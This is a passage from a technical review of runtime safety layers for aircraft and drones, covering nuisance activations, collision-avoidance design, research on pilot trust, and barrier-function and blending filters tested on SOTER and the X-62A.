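With one-out-of-two voting, the layer misses a danger only if both channels miss it, but a false alarm from either channel triggers it. This suits a system whose false alarms do little harm. With two-out-of-three, either error requires at least two wrong channels, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Both error rates are more than 30 times lower than with a single channel.

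This calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. Three computers that use the same terrain map will all miss a hill that the map leaves out. Suppose one tenth of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects all three, so that each channel has a shared error on 0.1 per cent of sorties and an independent error on 0.9 per cent. The error rate under two-out-of-three voting then roughly quadruples, from 0.03 to about 0.12 per cent. With danger on one sortie in 100,000, the share of true activations drops from about 1 in 31 to 1 in 125.

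Adding more channels does not solve this. Commercial aviation requires its most serious failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, a standard that Hobbs and colleagues cite. A majority vote among 11 channels, each with a 1 per cent error rate, would fail less than once in a billion uses if the errors were independent, but about once in 1,000 with the shared cause.

Real independence requires different sources of information. For a ground-collision system, a forward-looking radar could check the stored map. In combat, however, an enemy can detect the radar's emissions.

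### Measuring both errors in light aircraft

Two FAA-sponsored evaluations show how hard it is to measure protection and nuisance activations together. Both tested light-aircraft versions of a ground-collision avoidance system that NASA designed.

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which an autopilot deliberately flew a Cessna 172 toward the ground over southern California, with random speeds, bank angles and winds. The avoidance system activated 49,804 times in 64,493 runs, and 771 of those activations ended in a crash, giving a protection rate of 98.45 per cent. Many of the failures happened near stalling speed and in steep mountains, where a light aircraft has little ability to climb away.

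This score rewards early activation because any activation that did not end in a crash counted as a success, however early it began. Most recoveries cleared the ground by more than the system's 50-foot buffer, which Hook and colleagues took as a sign that the system was prone to nuisance activations. The terrain map contributed to the problem because NASA's compression method raises the terrain slightly to keep errors on the safe side. In this region, the map was typically about 15 feet too high.

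To measure nuisance activations, the team ran the system on tracking data from 8,241 real flight segments, which covered 3,377 hours of flying by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles. The system would have activated at least once in 34 per cent of the segments and a total of 6,757 times, or about twice per flight hour. Most of these activations would have occurred near runways, often while pilots were practising repeated landings and take-offs.

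The system already suppressed activations inside a rectangle around each known runway. In one month's data, this suppression cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819 and raised the share of segments with no activations from 40 to 66 per cent. Many of the remaining activations happened just outside a rectangle. Hook and colleagues suggested suppressing activations within a set distance of the runway instead. This would prevent more false activations, but it would also leave any aircraft about to hit the ground inside the larger area unprotected.

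The 34 per cent figure is rough. The tracking data gave an aircraft's position once a second at best and did not include its bank angle, so the team estimated the missing values. Position errors sometimes showed an aircraft beside the runway when it was on the runway. A few activations were justified, such as those during practice emergency landings away from an airport.

Even so, most activations would be false because the accidents the system could prevent are so rare. US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019, according to LeClair and colleagues, and research cited by Hook and colleagues suggests that a ground-collision system could prevent up to 26 per cent of them. That is about one preventable fatal accident every 390,000 hours. At two activations an hour, pilots would experience nearly 800,000 activations for each preventable fatal accident. This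 comparison applies a national accident rate to flying around one airport, but no plausible correction would make most of the activations true.

LeClair and colleagues judged a different version of the software more favourably after flying it in a real aircraft. They considered its nuisance rate low over 53 sorties and 61.3 hours, including flight 500 feet above the ground. It also avoided the ground when they recreated past accidents.

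They proposed a limit of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours for cruising over mountains at 1,000 feet or more above the ground. For continuous flight at the minimum permitted clearance, they would allow up to one every ten hours, a hundred times the rate, because nuisances are much harder to avoid at low level. They expect military systems to produce some nuisances too, partly because of the demands of combat missions.

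The flight test was too short to check the stricter limit. Even if a system had no nuisance activations in 61.3 hours, its true rate could be as high as one in 20 hours, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation. A system that exactly met the limit would still activate unnecessarily about 390 times for every fatal accident it could prevent.

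### Putting a price on an alert

Airliner collision avoidance is the best-documented example of engineers accounting for the drawbacks of alerts in a system's design. Regulators require large airliners to carry a system that warns of nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems close, issues a "resolution advisory", such as an instruction to climb or descend. The pilot then flies the manoeuvre. The older system is TCAS, and its successor is ACAS X, whose airliner version is ACAS Xa. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, covers both because both meet Europe's current requirement.

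TCAS projects two aircraft forward in straight lines and issues an advisory if they would come too close too soon. Katz, Moss and colleagues report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) that its nuisance alerts increased as the skies became busier, especially near airports where pilots keep apart by sight. Engineers struggled to fix this because the system's many rules interacted, so the effects of changing one on safety and alert rates could be hard to predict. Mid-air collisions are also extremely rare, with jet airliners now having about one every 650 million flight hours.

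The designers of ACAS X replaced the rules with a table of penalties. They assigned a large penalty to a near collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how a computer fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. For each situation and action, the computer adds the penalty for any alert to the probability-weighted average penalty of the situations that could follow. In flight, the system looks up the action with the lowest total penalty once a second.

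This resembles the likelihood-ratio rule, except that the system can also wait for better evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a collision counts as a loss of 1 and an advisory as a loss of 0.01. An advisory now would leave a 0.1 per cent chance of collision, giving an expected loss of 0.011. If the system waits a few seconds, there is a 95 per cent chance that the other aircraft will prove to be no threat. In the other 5 per cent of cases, a late advisory will fail 4 per cent of the time, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.0025. Waiting therefore has the lower expected loss and avoids 19 of every 20 advisories, but it doubles the chance of collision to 0.2 per cent. If late advisories failed 30 per cent of the time, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.0155, and the system should issue the advisory at once.

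Simplified versions of the real table show the same behaviour. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it can be best to wait until it is clear which will pass above the other. In the last few seconds, the system stays silent because no manoeuvre could help.

Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of adjusting the penalties and retesting, as the developers looked for a balance acceptable to regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations. Once they had agreed on a balance, they could change the system's behaviour by loading a new table, without rewriting its code. An air force could prepare a separate table for combat, but it would first have to decide how many interrupted evasive turns are as bad as one lost aircraft.

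The new method both reduced alerts and improved safety. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared ACAS Xa with the latest version of TCAS in simulated encounters representing about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa issued about 60 per cent fewer resolution advisories, and its safety benefit was 16 to 24 per cent greater when pilots followed them. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, likewise reported that ACAS Xa would reduce the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20 per cent. These gains came from a better model of what the aircraft might do next, and widening the old threshold could not have produced both.

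TCAS remained slightly more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xa issued advisories in only 85 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 97 per cent for TCAS. In all the encounters where ACAS Xa gave no advisory, the aircraft were closing on each other very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa in Europe, but wanted its training material to warn pilots that some very close encounters would not trigger an advisory.

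## How false activations change what operators do

Designers of safety layers often assume that too many unnecessary interventions will make pilots stop trusting the layer and then switch it off. The loss of trust and the switching off need separate evidence, because people can leave on a system they distrust or turn off one they trust. Researchers have studied trust most closely with Auto-GCAS, interviewing and surveying its pilots before and after it entered service. Their results rely on what pilots told them, not on records of whether pilots switched the system off.

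### Test pilots and the fear of interference

Auto-GCAS met "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of 2017 US Air Force slides put online by ASASI, a society of air-safety investigators. The slides attribute its later acceptance partly to extensive interviews and surveys of pilots, and partly to a design that was repeatedly revised and showed pilots what it was doing.

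The fullest account of how the resistance faded comes from 15 experimental test pilots who had flown the system. They completed an online questionnaire and then gave interviews, which the researchers analysed for common themes. Lyons and colleagues report that the system's demonstrated ability to avoid false alarms contributed most to the pilots' trust, followed by its reliability in preventing crashes. The pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it resembled what they had been trained to do. They became much more accepting of the system once they stopped worrying about interference.

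For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, part of the same case study, Koltai, Ho and colleagues asked the pilots to plot their trust against the system's capability, and eleven did. Their trust tended to start well below the diagonal line where trust matches capability and to end just under it. Although pilots are trained to keep control, most of the pilots also said they would be comfortable with a computer that does the whole job and then tells the human what it did, which is level seven on a standard ten-level scale of automation.

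Niedober and colleagues put similar questions to 15 engineers and asked them to guess where the pilots would fall on the graph. One engineer marked two points, one for the pilots' trust that the system would save the aircraft and another for their trust that it would not interfere with the mission. A pilot may be sure that the layer will catch a real dive and still expect it to ruin an attack run. A record of saves would not reassure that pilot about interference.

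The interviews provide only limited evidence about false activations. The pilots had worked with Auto-GCAS for a median of two and a half years, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this closeness to the programme may have made the answers too favourable. The study also had no comparison group flying a version that often activated falsely. The pilots were explaining why they trusted a system that rarely interfered with their flying, so their answers can't show how much trust they would lose after one false activation or several.

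Koltai and colleagues found a motive for switching off Auto-GCAS that has little to do with nuisance activations. A number of pilots told the researchers that the system would be good for their colleagues but that they themselves did not need it. Some decision-makers took the harsher view that good pilots don't crash, and the researchers heard the saying "CFIT weeds out the weak" (CFIT is controlled flight into terrain). The system's promoters responded by presenting it as a way to improve combat ability as well as safety.

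Pilots who believe they are immune are in effect assuming that their own probability of danger is close to zero. Under the decision rule in the previous section, almost any number of false activations is then too many. Better sensors would not change these pilots' minds, but a convincing story about a skilled colleague might.

### Squadron pilots after 2014

Test pilots are few and unusual, so it mattered more how ordinary squadrons would react. The Air Force Research Laboratory began a four-year field study once Auto-GCAS was in service. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) lists the bases researchers planned to visit, from Utah and Alaska to Italy and South Korea, and mentions a large survey released in April 2015.

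Richardson, Truong and colleagues (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, analysed survey answers from 142 active-duty operational F-16 pilots, collected shortly after the system was first fielded. The model holds that people use a technology when they find it useful and easy to use. The researchers grouped the answers into three factors (perceived usefulness, perceived ease of use and usage) and estimated how strongly each predicted the next.

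*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, a later paper on the same survey, reports only a medium-sized relationship between ease of use and usefulness. The standardised path from usefulness to usage was much stronger, at 0.70. Pilots who scored one standard deviation higher on usefulness scored, on average, 0.7 standard deviations higher on usage.

The "usage" measure came from pilots' stated confidence in the system, and nobody checked whether they actually left it on, so the result is limited evidence that pilots who see the point of a safety layer will keep using it. A pilot who felt enthusiastic about Auto-GCAS on the day of the survey would probably have scored high on both measures, which would strengthen the path between them regardless of what that pilot did in the air. A confident pilot might also turn the system off for one kind of mission and leave it on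 for all others.

Also, only about 12 per cent of the respondents, or some 17 pilots, had ever had the system take control from them. The survey therefore captured pilots' expectations and the system's reputation much more than reactions to nuisance activations.

The timing probably helped the system's reputation. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in November and December 2014, and within four months of its introduction the system had saved two others. Air Force Magazine reported that one of the rescued pilots wrote to the developers about having personally known both of the dead men. Squadrons rarely see so clearly what a safety layer is for, and a survey taken after several quiet years with a few false pull-ups might have had different results.

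*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots during the first year of the field study. Pilots generally received the system well and trusted it to an appropriate degree. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware rather than the idea of automatic recovery. Some units temporarily restricted the system because of hardware faults. Switch records would therefore need careful reading too, because they would show the system off in squadrons whose pilots did not object to it.

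Pilots reported that an activation did not damage their reputation, which surprised the researchers. The result could easily have been different, since some people in the community believed that only weak pilots hit the ground. If a squadron treated every activation as proof of bad flying, its pilots would have a reason to disable even a perfectly timed safety layer, and the correct activations would embarrass them most.

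The Auto-GCAS studies are fair evidence that a safety layer with very few nuisance activations can win over sceptical pilots. They hardly test whether frequent nuisance activations would turn pilots against it. The best evidence from the same aircraft that they would is still that pilots ignored or switched off the earlier warning systems. But those systems also differed from Auto-GCAS in other ways, and nobody varied their false-alarm rates to measure the effect.

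### Obeying an alarm and relying on silence

Laboratory researchers, who can set the false-alarm rate, usually follow the psychologist Joachim Meyer in separating two kinds of dependence on alarms. Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it doesn't. A pilot who climbs at once on hearing a terrain warning is complying, and one who stops checking the altimeter because no warning has sounded is relying.

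Intuitively, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed detections should reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). They had 32 students perform a tracking task, which demands constant small corrections, while monitoring a simulated system for failures with an automatic diagnostic aid. The aid was prone to false alarms for some students and to misses for others.

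As expected, misses appeared to affect only reliance. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than misses did. This is probably because people who no longer believe an alarm start checking the raw information themselves, even when the alarm is silent, and so lose much of the benefit of the aid.

This result is evidence against an assumption in the design of warnings, that a false alarm takes up only a moment's attention. But the participants were students at a computer, and their errors put nobody at risk, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a cockpit.

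Other experiments suggest that people are slower to give up on a bad aid than this might imply. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit traffic displays, summarises research in which people kept relying on automation after its reliability had dropped below about 75 per cent, even when they would have done better to ignore it. The paper notes that trust also depends on how obvious the errors are. An unwanted 5 g pull-up is an extremely obvious error.

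The 75 per cent figure is hard to apply to a runtime safety layer. In the previous section's bell-curve picture, it corresponds to curves for safe and dangerous cases that are 1.35 standard deviations apart, compared with about 5.1 for the layer in that section's first example. That layer is far more accurate than anything near the laboratory threshold, yet nearly all its activations were false. Pilots experience the layer through its activations, and these experiments don't show whether they would judge it by its high overall accuracy or by its poor record when it acts.

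Compliance also works differently when a safety layer takes control. A pilot complies with Auto-GCAS by letting the recovery run instead of overriding it. A pilot who has lost patience can also switch the system off in advance. This is more drastic than ignoring an alarm, because the alarm will still sound the next time and the pilot may heed it then. Even a modest loss of confidence could therefore have severe effects if the pilot can act on it only by switching the system off.

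Operators sometimes refuse to comply for reasons unrelated to past false alarms. In a doctoral thesis on why pilots don't follow the commands of alerting systems, Amy Pritchett identified lack of confidence as one cause and disagreement as another. A pilot looking at different information may have already decided on a different action from the one the system commands. In her final experiment, people reacted more consistently when the display showed the criteria behind the alert.

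Her result suggests that showing pilots the layer's map would be a simple way to reduce one part of the problem. A pilot who sees a ridge ahead on that map can tell whether the layer or the pilot is wrong about it. The map would not help when the pilot agrees with it about the ridge but has a good reason to fly close.

### A field test of crying wolf

People exposed to many false alarms may respond late, or not at all, to a true one, a worry known as the cry-wolf effect. The strongest challenge to it comes from air traffic control, where software alerts controllers when two aircraft seem about to come too close. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 of these alerts, using recorded aircraft tracks to work out which were true and how controllers responded.

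About 45 per cent of the alerts were false, and the share varied from 28 to 58 per cent between control centres. If false alerts dulled the controllers' responses, the centres with more of them should have had slower reactions and more neglected conflicts. Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that these were true alerts or that controllers responded later. They seemed to be ignoring alerts that needed no response. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

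This is in some respects better evidence than a laboratory study, because the controllers were professionals handling real traffic. It shows that a false-alarm rate of nearly one half does not always produce the cry-wolf effect. However, it is not enough evidence to tell an air force that nuisance activations are harmless.

The controllers had their own radar picture, so they could tell a false alert from a true one at a glance. A pilot who is disoriented in cloud or unconscious cannot make that check. More than half of the controllers' alerts were true, which regularly showed them that the software was worth having. A squadron may wait decades for a true activation of its ground-collision system.

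The two studies are compatible if the effect of a false alarm depends on how easily people can recognise it. Students who could not easily tell which alarms were false began to discount them all, while controllers who could tell discounted only the false ones. On that reading, designers might preserve trust by making a layer's errors easier to recognise, even if they cannot make those errors much rarer. But an automatic recovery has to begin too late for anyone to review it, so operators would need the explanation before the activation, as with the chevrons, or afterwards in the debriefing.

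### Whether distrust spreads to other machines

A pilot may soon fly with several automated systems at once, each with its own error rate. When one unreliable system lowers trust in all of them, psychologists call it the pull-down effect, and earlier laboratory research found signs of it. If pilots reacted this way, a safety layer prone to false activations on one drone could lead them to disable reliable layers on the others.

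Researchers from the US Air Force and two contractors looked for the effect among 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes six scenarios. In each, a pilot supervised four combat drones, reported odd behaviour and picked one drone to strike a ground target. Four of the scenarios included a drone that made errors, and in the other two all the drones worked perfectly.

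The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested different capabilities, to see if this would help the pilots tell them apart, but it made no detectable difference. The pilots apparently judged each drone by its own performance. The unreliable drone increased their workload because they had to watch it more closely.

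The non-significant result does not rule out a real effect, because the study had only 13 participants. In a simple comparison of each pilot's ratings under two conditions, a sample that small reliably detects only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is large by the standards of psychology. Joseph Lyons, who led the study, called for replication. The drones' mistakes also happened at a distance, and none wrenched the pilot's own aircraft out of a turn. A shock of that kind might affect a pilot's view of automation more widely.

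Outside the laboratory, distrust can spread through simple confusion. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS did not work, based on the crash of an aircraft without it. Some pilots believed they had flown Auto-GCAS when they had flown a different system. The researchers blamed this confusion on heavy acronym use, similar names for different systems, the programme's long history and possibly rumours started by its opponents.

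In a squadron, most of what people know about a rare activation is hearsay, so one false pull-up by a poorly tuned system might damage the reputation of a well-tuned one with a similar name at another base. The simulator study could not have detected this, because each pilot could see which drone was misbehaving. Koltai and colleagues also found that test pilots were more inclined to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it than when a manager or engineer did. The pilots who tell these stories therefore have a good deal of influence over whether a safety layer stays on.

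### Taking control from a machine that works

Distrust predicts disengagement less reliably than is usually assumed. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023 with a two-seat light aircraft that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot on board could disengage the autonomy software at any time and fly by hand.

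Three engineers and two pilots later reviewed the cockpit videos and flight data and rated their trust on a scale from zero to one. They also rated a threshold, the level of trust they needed at that moment to leave the software in control. A pilot intervenes when the threshold exceeds their trust, either because trust has fallen or because the situation demands more of it.

During taxiing, for example, the software accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would. In one sample run, the pilot's trust stayed fairly steady, but impatience raised the trust threshold until the pilot took over. The software was too cautious for someone who wanted to get on with the test. Nothing had failed, nobody had been in danger, and the engineers watching the same run thought the system was performing as it should.

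This suggests that operators may switch off a runtime safety layer simply because it is too conservative, even if it has never activated falsely and they distrust it little. A squadron that regularly turns the layer off could therefore still report healthy levels of trust in a survey.

The threshold also changed with the phase of flight. It rose during take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch, and was highest during landing. Just after lift-off, any sudden nose-down movement raised the pilots' stress and reduced their trust in the system, even when the movement was safe. Trust grew slowly in cruise, where the software consistently flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilots did. If combat pilots react similarly, a false activation at low level would be far more likely to provoke a switch-off than the same activation at altitude, because pilots would be demanding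 more from the system at low level.

To measure how the aircraft responded, the team sometimes had to rock it back and forth at increasing speed. The pilots tolerated larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that the software had finer control. An automatic 5 g pull-up may therefore feel harsher than one the pilot chose to make. This is a reason for caution about tuning a layer's timing from manoeuvres that pilots flew by hand, as the Auto-GCAS team did.

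These findings are suggestive at best. The only five participants had carried out the original tests themselves, and they reconstructed their trust from recordings, partly by noting when the pilot had disengaged the software. They may therefore have inferred a drop in trust from the disengagement that followed it. Several authors also work for Ribbit, the Canadian company that developed the software. Finally, the pilots were supervising a primary controller, so the human was the safety layer overriding the machine.

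### When pilots trust the layer too much

Reducing nuisance activations carries a risk, because pilots may fly closer to the ground if a safety layer never bothers them and always seems to work. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably with it. The researchers connected this to a culture that encourages fighter pilots to use every available tool to gain an advantage.

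In the experiments' terms, this is excessive reliance. Three pilots out of 15 are too few to estimate how common the habit would be in squadrons, but these were test pilots, professionally trained to be sceptical, who knew the system's limits better than almost anyone.

The test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons on the head-up display would encourage this habit. Developmental test pilots typically wanted them off by default, according to Koltai and colleagues, while operational test pilots typically wanted them on. Supporters argued that the chevrons let pilots recover on their own before the system activated. In the first-year field study, Ho and colleagues found that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations.

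To settle the question by measurement rather than opinion, Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment that would give the chevrons to only some pilots and compare how low each group flew.

The same worry returned during flight tests of the F-35's version of Auto-GCAS. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, a tester named Hamilton warned that pilots should not rely on the system too heavily, and stressed that it must cause no nuisance problems. Both demands are reasonable, but preventing nuisance activations makes over-reliance more likely.

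A rough calculation shows how much bolder flying it would take to cancel a safety layer's benefit. If the layer prevents 98 per cent of the crashes that would otherwise happen, pilots would have to get into danger 50 times as often, which is hard to imagine. But if the layer is switched off half the time and the pilots keep their bolder habits throughout, it prevents only 49 per cent of crashes, and doubling the number of dangerous situations is enough to cancel its benefit. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the layer handles the new dangers as well as the old ones, although lower flying leaves less room for errors in the map.

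## What conservative limits cost in performance and how newer filters reduce it

A pilot in the light-aircraft tests lost patience with software that taxied too cautiously. Overly tight limits in a safety layer can similarly make a truck brake early, a vehicle turn wide or a drone arrive late. Engineers can measure this lost performance, and newer designs recover part of it, usually with some other drawback.

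### Where the lost room goes

Much of the conservatism comes from how engineers prove that a filter is safe. They usually look for a set of states with a simple shape, such as an ellipse, that the vehicle provably cannot leave while the backup controller is flying it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a vehicle on a straight line that must keep its position and speed between −1 and 1, and can accelerate by at most 1 in either direction. On a graph of position against speed, the states from which it could stay within both limits cover an area of about 3.67. Their ellipse covers about 2.75, so it excludes about a quarter of the safe states.

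The loss tends to grow with the number of variables. A simplified aircraft model typically has eight, which can be split into four pairs. If each pair removed a quarter of the remaining safe states, the model would keep 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent, of them.

A guarantee for a real vehicle also has to cover disturbances. Designers pick a bound, such as the strongest gust they expect, and shrink the safe set until the backup works even if that gust blows from the worst direction throughout the manoeuvre. On a calm day none of this margin is needed, but the vehicle still cannot use it.

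A layer that simulates its backup manoeuvre needs a buffer for forecast errors, which grow quickly with time. If the model is wrong about the vehicle's acceleration by 0.5 m/s², the predicted position is off by 1 metre after two seconds and by 25 metres after ten. A backup manoeuvre that takes longer therefore needs a much larger buffer. Hobbs and colleagues describe a compromise in which engineers work out a modest safe region in advance and the layer simulates only until the vehicle reaches that region.

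Sensor errors require a buffer too, and its size depends on how designers combine the errors. The worked dive for Auto-GCAS needed an allowance of 98 metres because the calculation added five worst-case errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and each allowance covers 95 per cent of cases, a combined allowance of about 47 metres (the square root of the sum of the squares) gives the same 95 per cent cover. The system could then wait until about 0.4 seconds were available, instead of nearly 0.8, but its guarantee would hold only with a stated probability.

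### Four measures of conservatism

Each of the four measures that Hobbs and colleagues suggest for comparing safety layers has a blind spot.

| Measure | How engineers calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time under backup control | Seconds or control cycles with the backup in command | Harm done by a single short takeover |
| Size of the change in command | Gap between the command the operator gave and the one the vehicle received | Small changes that spoil a precise task, such as aiming |
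| Distance from the limit at activation | Metres or seconds left, such as time available in Auto-GCAS | How long the intervention lasts |
| Volume of the safe set | Share of all states in which the primary controller may operate | Whether the forbidden states are ones the mission needs |

Comparisons of time under backup control are fair only if both layers supervise the same primary controller on the same task, since a controller that often approaches unsafe states would trigger any backup more often. The volume of the safe set doesn't depend on the primary controller, but it gives states that no aircraft ever visits the same weight as those a squadron uses every day. None of the four metrics shows whether the mission succeeded.

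### Switching to the backup or trimming the command

A newer family of layers searches for the safe command closest to the operator's instead of switching to the backup. Hobbs and colleagues call these layers active set invariance filters. Most of them use a control barrier function h, whose value measures the remaining margin and reaches zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter permits any command that does not make h shrink too fast.

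For the truck approaching a wall, a suitable margin is h = 2ad − v², where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the full braking deceleration. It is positive as long as the truck can still stop. Suppose the filter lets h shrink at a rate of at most k × h per second. The truck's acceleration may then be no greater than

kh / (2v) − a.

At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and the filter requires full braking. Further from the wall, it requires less braking or none. If the driver holds a steady speed, the filter starts braking 1/k seconds before the last possible moment to brake. The truck in the earlier example reaches that last moment 25 metres from the wall, so the filter starts braking at 45 metres with k = 1 and at 30 metres with k = 4.

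The filter makes smaller changes to the command than the switching layer but over a longer time, so the two score differently on the measures. In the earlier example, the switching layer went straight from no braking to full braking at 25.5 metres and stopped the truck in 2.5 seconds. The filter with k = 1 began 20 metres earlier but braked at only about 3 m/s² after half a second and 4.6 m/s² after a full second, and it took about four seconds to bring the truck almost to a standstill. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both kinds of layer on a vehicle accelerating toward an obstacle, the filters were slightly more conservative than the switches.

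The main advantage of a filter is that it acts smoothly near the boundary, where a switching layer stutters. It also leaves the operator some influence over the vehicle. But it generally needs more computing power, because every cycle it must calculate how each possible command would change the margin and solve a small optimisation problem.

Fighter pilots may not like a smooth filter. The Auto-GCAS flight study found that they wanted recoveries to be late and hard, while a gentle filter acts early and softly. With k below about 0.67, the filter would start to act more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment, which is outside the nuisance budget. But the pilots in that study judged complete recoveries. They might not mind, or even notice, a slight resistance on the stick that leaves them in control.

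### What a switching layer cost a drone

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives the most useful figures on how much performance is lost when a robot switches to a backup controller. It presents a programming framework for building robots with runtime safety layers, and its test case was a drone patrolling a city. The primary controller was a fast, uncertified autopilot that sometimes overshot its turns and hit obstacles. The backup was a slower controller that the team had designed to be provably safe.

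At regular intervals, a monitor checks whether any possible command from the primary controller could cause a collision within the next two intervals. If so, it switches to the backup controller until the drone is far enough from danger. Longer intervals therefore make the system more conservative. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 3 metres in two intervals of 0.15 seconds, the value in the team's sample code, but 20 metres in two intervals of one second. With one-second intervals, the backup would fly the drone along most of a narrow street.

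The drone's battery protection is an example of designers accepting conservatism for convenience. The charge needed to land depends on the drone's height, but the team always used the charge needed from the greatest height the drone reaches, because they could calculate it in advance. Once the backup had taken over to save the battery, it kept control until the charge was back above 85 per cent.

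On a short course between obstacles, the drone took an average of 10 seconds with the primary controller alone, 14 with the safety layer and 24 with the cautious backup controller alone. The safety layer therefore made the trip 40 per cent longer, compared with 140 per cent for the backup. The 10-second average overstates how well the unprotected drone performed, because it was faster partly by flying in a way that risked a collision.

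In a longer test, the simulated drone flew about 1,505 kilometres between random points in 104 hours. The backup took over 109 times, or about once an hour, and the primary controller flew the drone for more than 96 per cent of the time. These figures suggest a much smaller performance loss than the 40 per cent delay on the short course, probably because that course kept the drone close to obstacles and the long test mostly didn't. An aircraft flying low through valleys would face conditions more like the short course, so a safety layer that reduces performance only slightly on average could still reduce it a lot on the missions where commanders most want it.

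The drone also crashed 34 times in the long test, each time because the computer did not run the backup controller soon enough after the monitor ordered the switch. Desai and colleagues believed that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes. Without one, between a quarter and a third of the dangerous situations ended in a crash, depending on whether the 109 takeovers include the 34 failures. The time under the primary controller does not reflect these crashes. The test conditions also favored the layer, because the obstacles never moved, the layer knew where they all were and there was no wind.

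### Blending commands on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested a smoother design, called Guardrails, on the X-62A VISTA. Their layer simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state and finds h, the smallest margin it would have along that path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−β × max(0, h)).

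The weight λ is 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control, and falls toward zero as the margin grows. For example, if the margin is in feet and β is 0.01, the backup supplies 5 per cent of the command at 300 feet from the edge and 37 per cent at 100 feet. Blending therefore always begins before the aircraft reaches a limit. A larger β delays blending but makes the handover more abrupt.

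This method needs less computing than an optimising filter, which helps with a complicated vehicle such as an aircraft. But λ depends only on the aircraft's state, not on the pilot's command. So close to a limit, the layer dilutes even a command that would take the aircraft away from it, until the margin has grown. An optimising filter would pass a harmless command through unchanged.

The backup manoeuvre on the X-62A was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g × tan φ), where V is the speed and φ the bank angle. At 200 metres per second, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres at 60 degrees of bank and 1.1 kilometres at 75 degrees, which loads the aircraft to 3.9 g. A 9 g turn would have a radius of less than half a kilometre. A gentler backup turn is wider, so the safety layer has to act sooner when the aircraft flies toward forbidden airspace.

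The team flew 14 test points on five flights in September 2024, and counted all 14 as successes. A human pilot, not an AI agent, flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits:

- **Load factor.** The layer had to keep the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick. The measured load overshot the limit by fractions of a g, because the layer capped only the command and the real controls responded in a more complicated way than its model assumed.
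- **Altitude.** The pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor at 18,700. The aircraft stayed between them, and λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always had some control.
- **Geofence.** The pilot flew straight at an invisible boundary. The layer turned the aircraft parallel to it and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll toward the boundary.
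- **Combined limits.** In the hardest tests, the pilot attacked the boundary, the floor and the load limit together, in one case repeatedly over ten minutes.

More margin on the commanded load could remove the overshoots, but it would make the layer more conservative. A better model of the controls could also remove them, though it would take more engineering.

Near the altitude floor, the layer intervened relatively far from the limit, which Singletary and colleagues acknowledge is conservative. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth between pilot and backup. Giving the backup more weight near the limit would reduce the bouncing, but the team chose to preserve the pilot's authority.

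An AI agent might make this worse, because the aircraft's behaviour near the limit depends on the commands it receives. A badly trained agent could push against the floor for the whole flight, whereas a human does so for a minute because the test card requires it.

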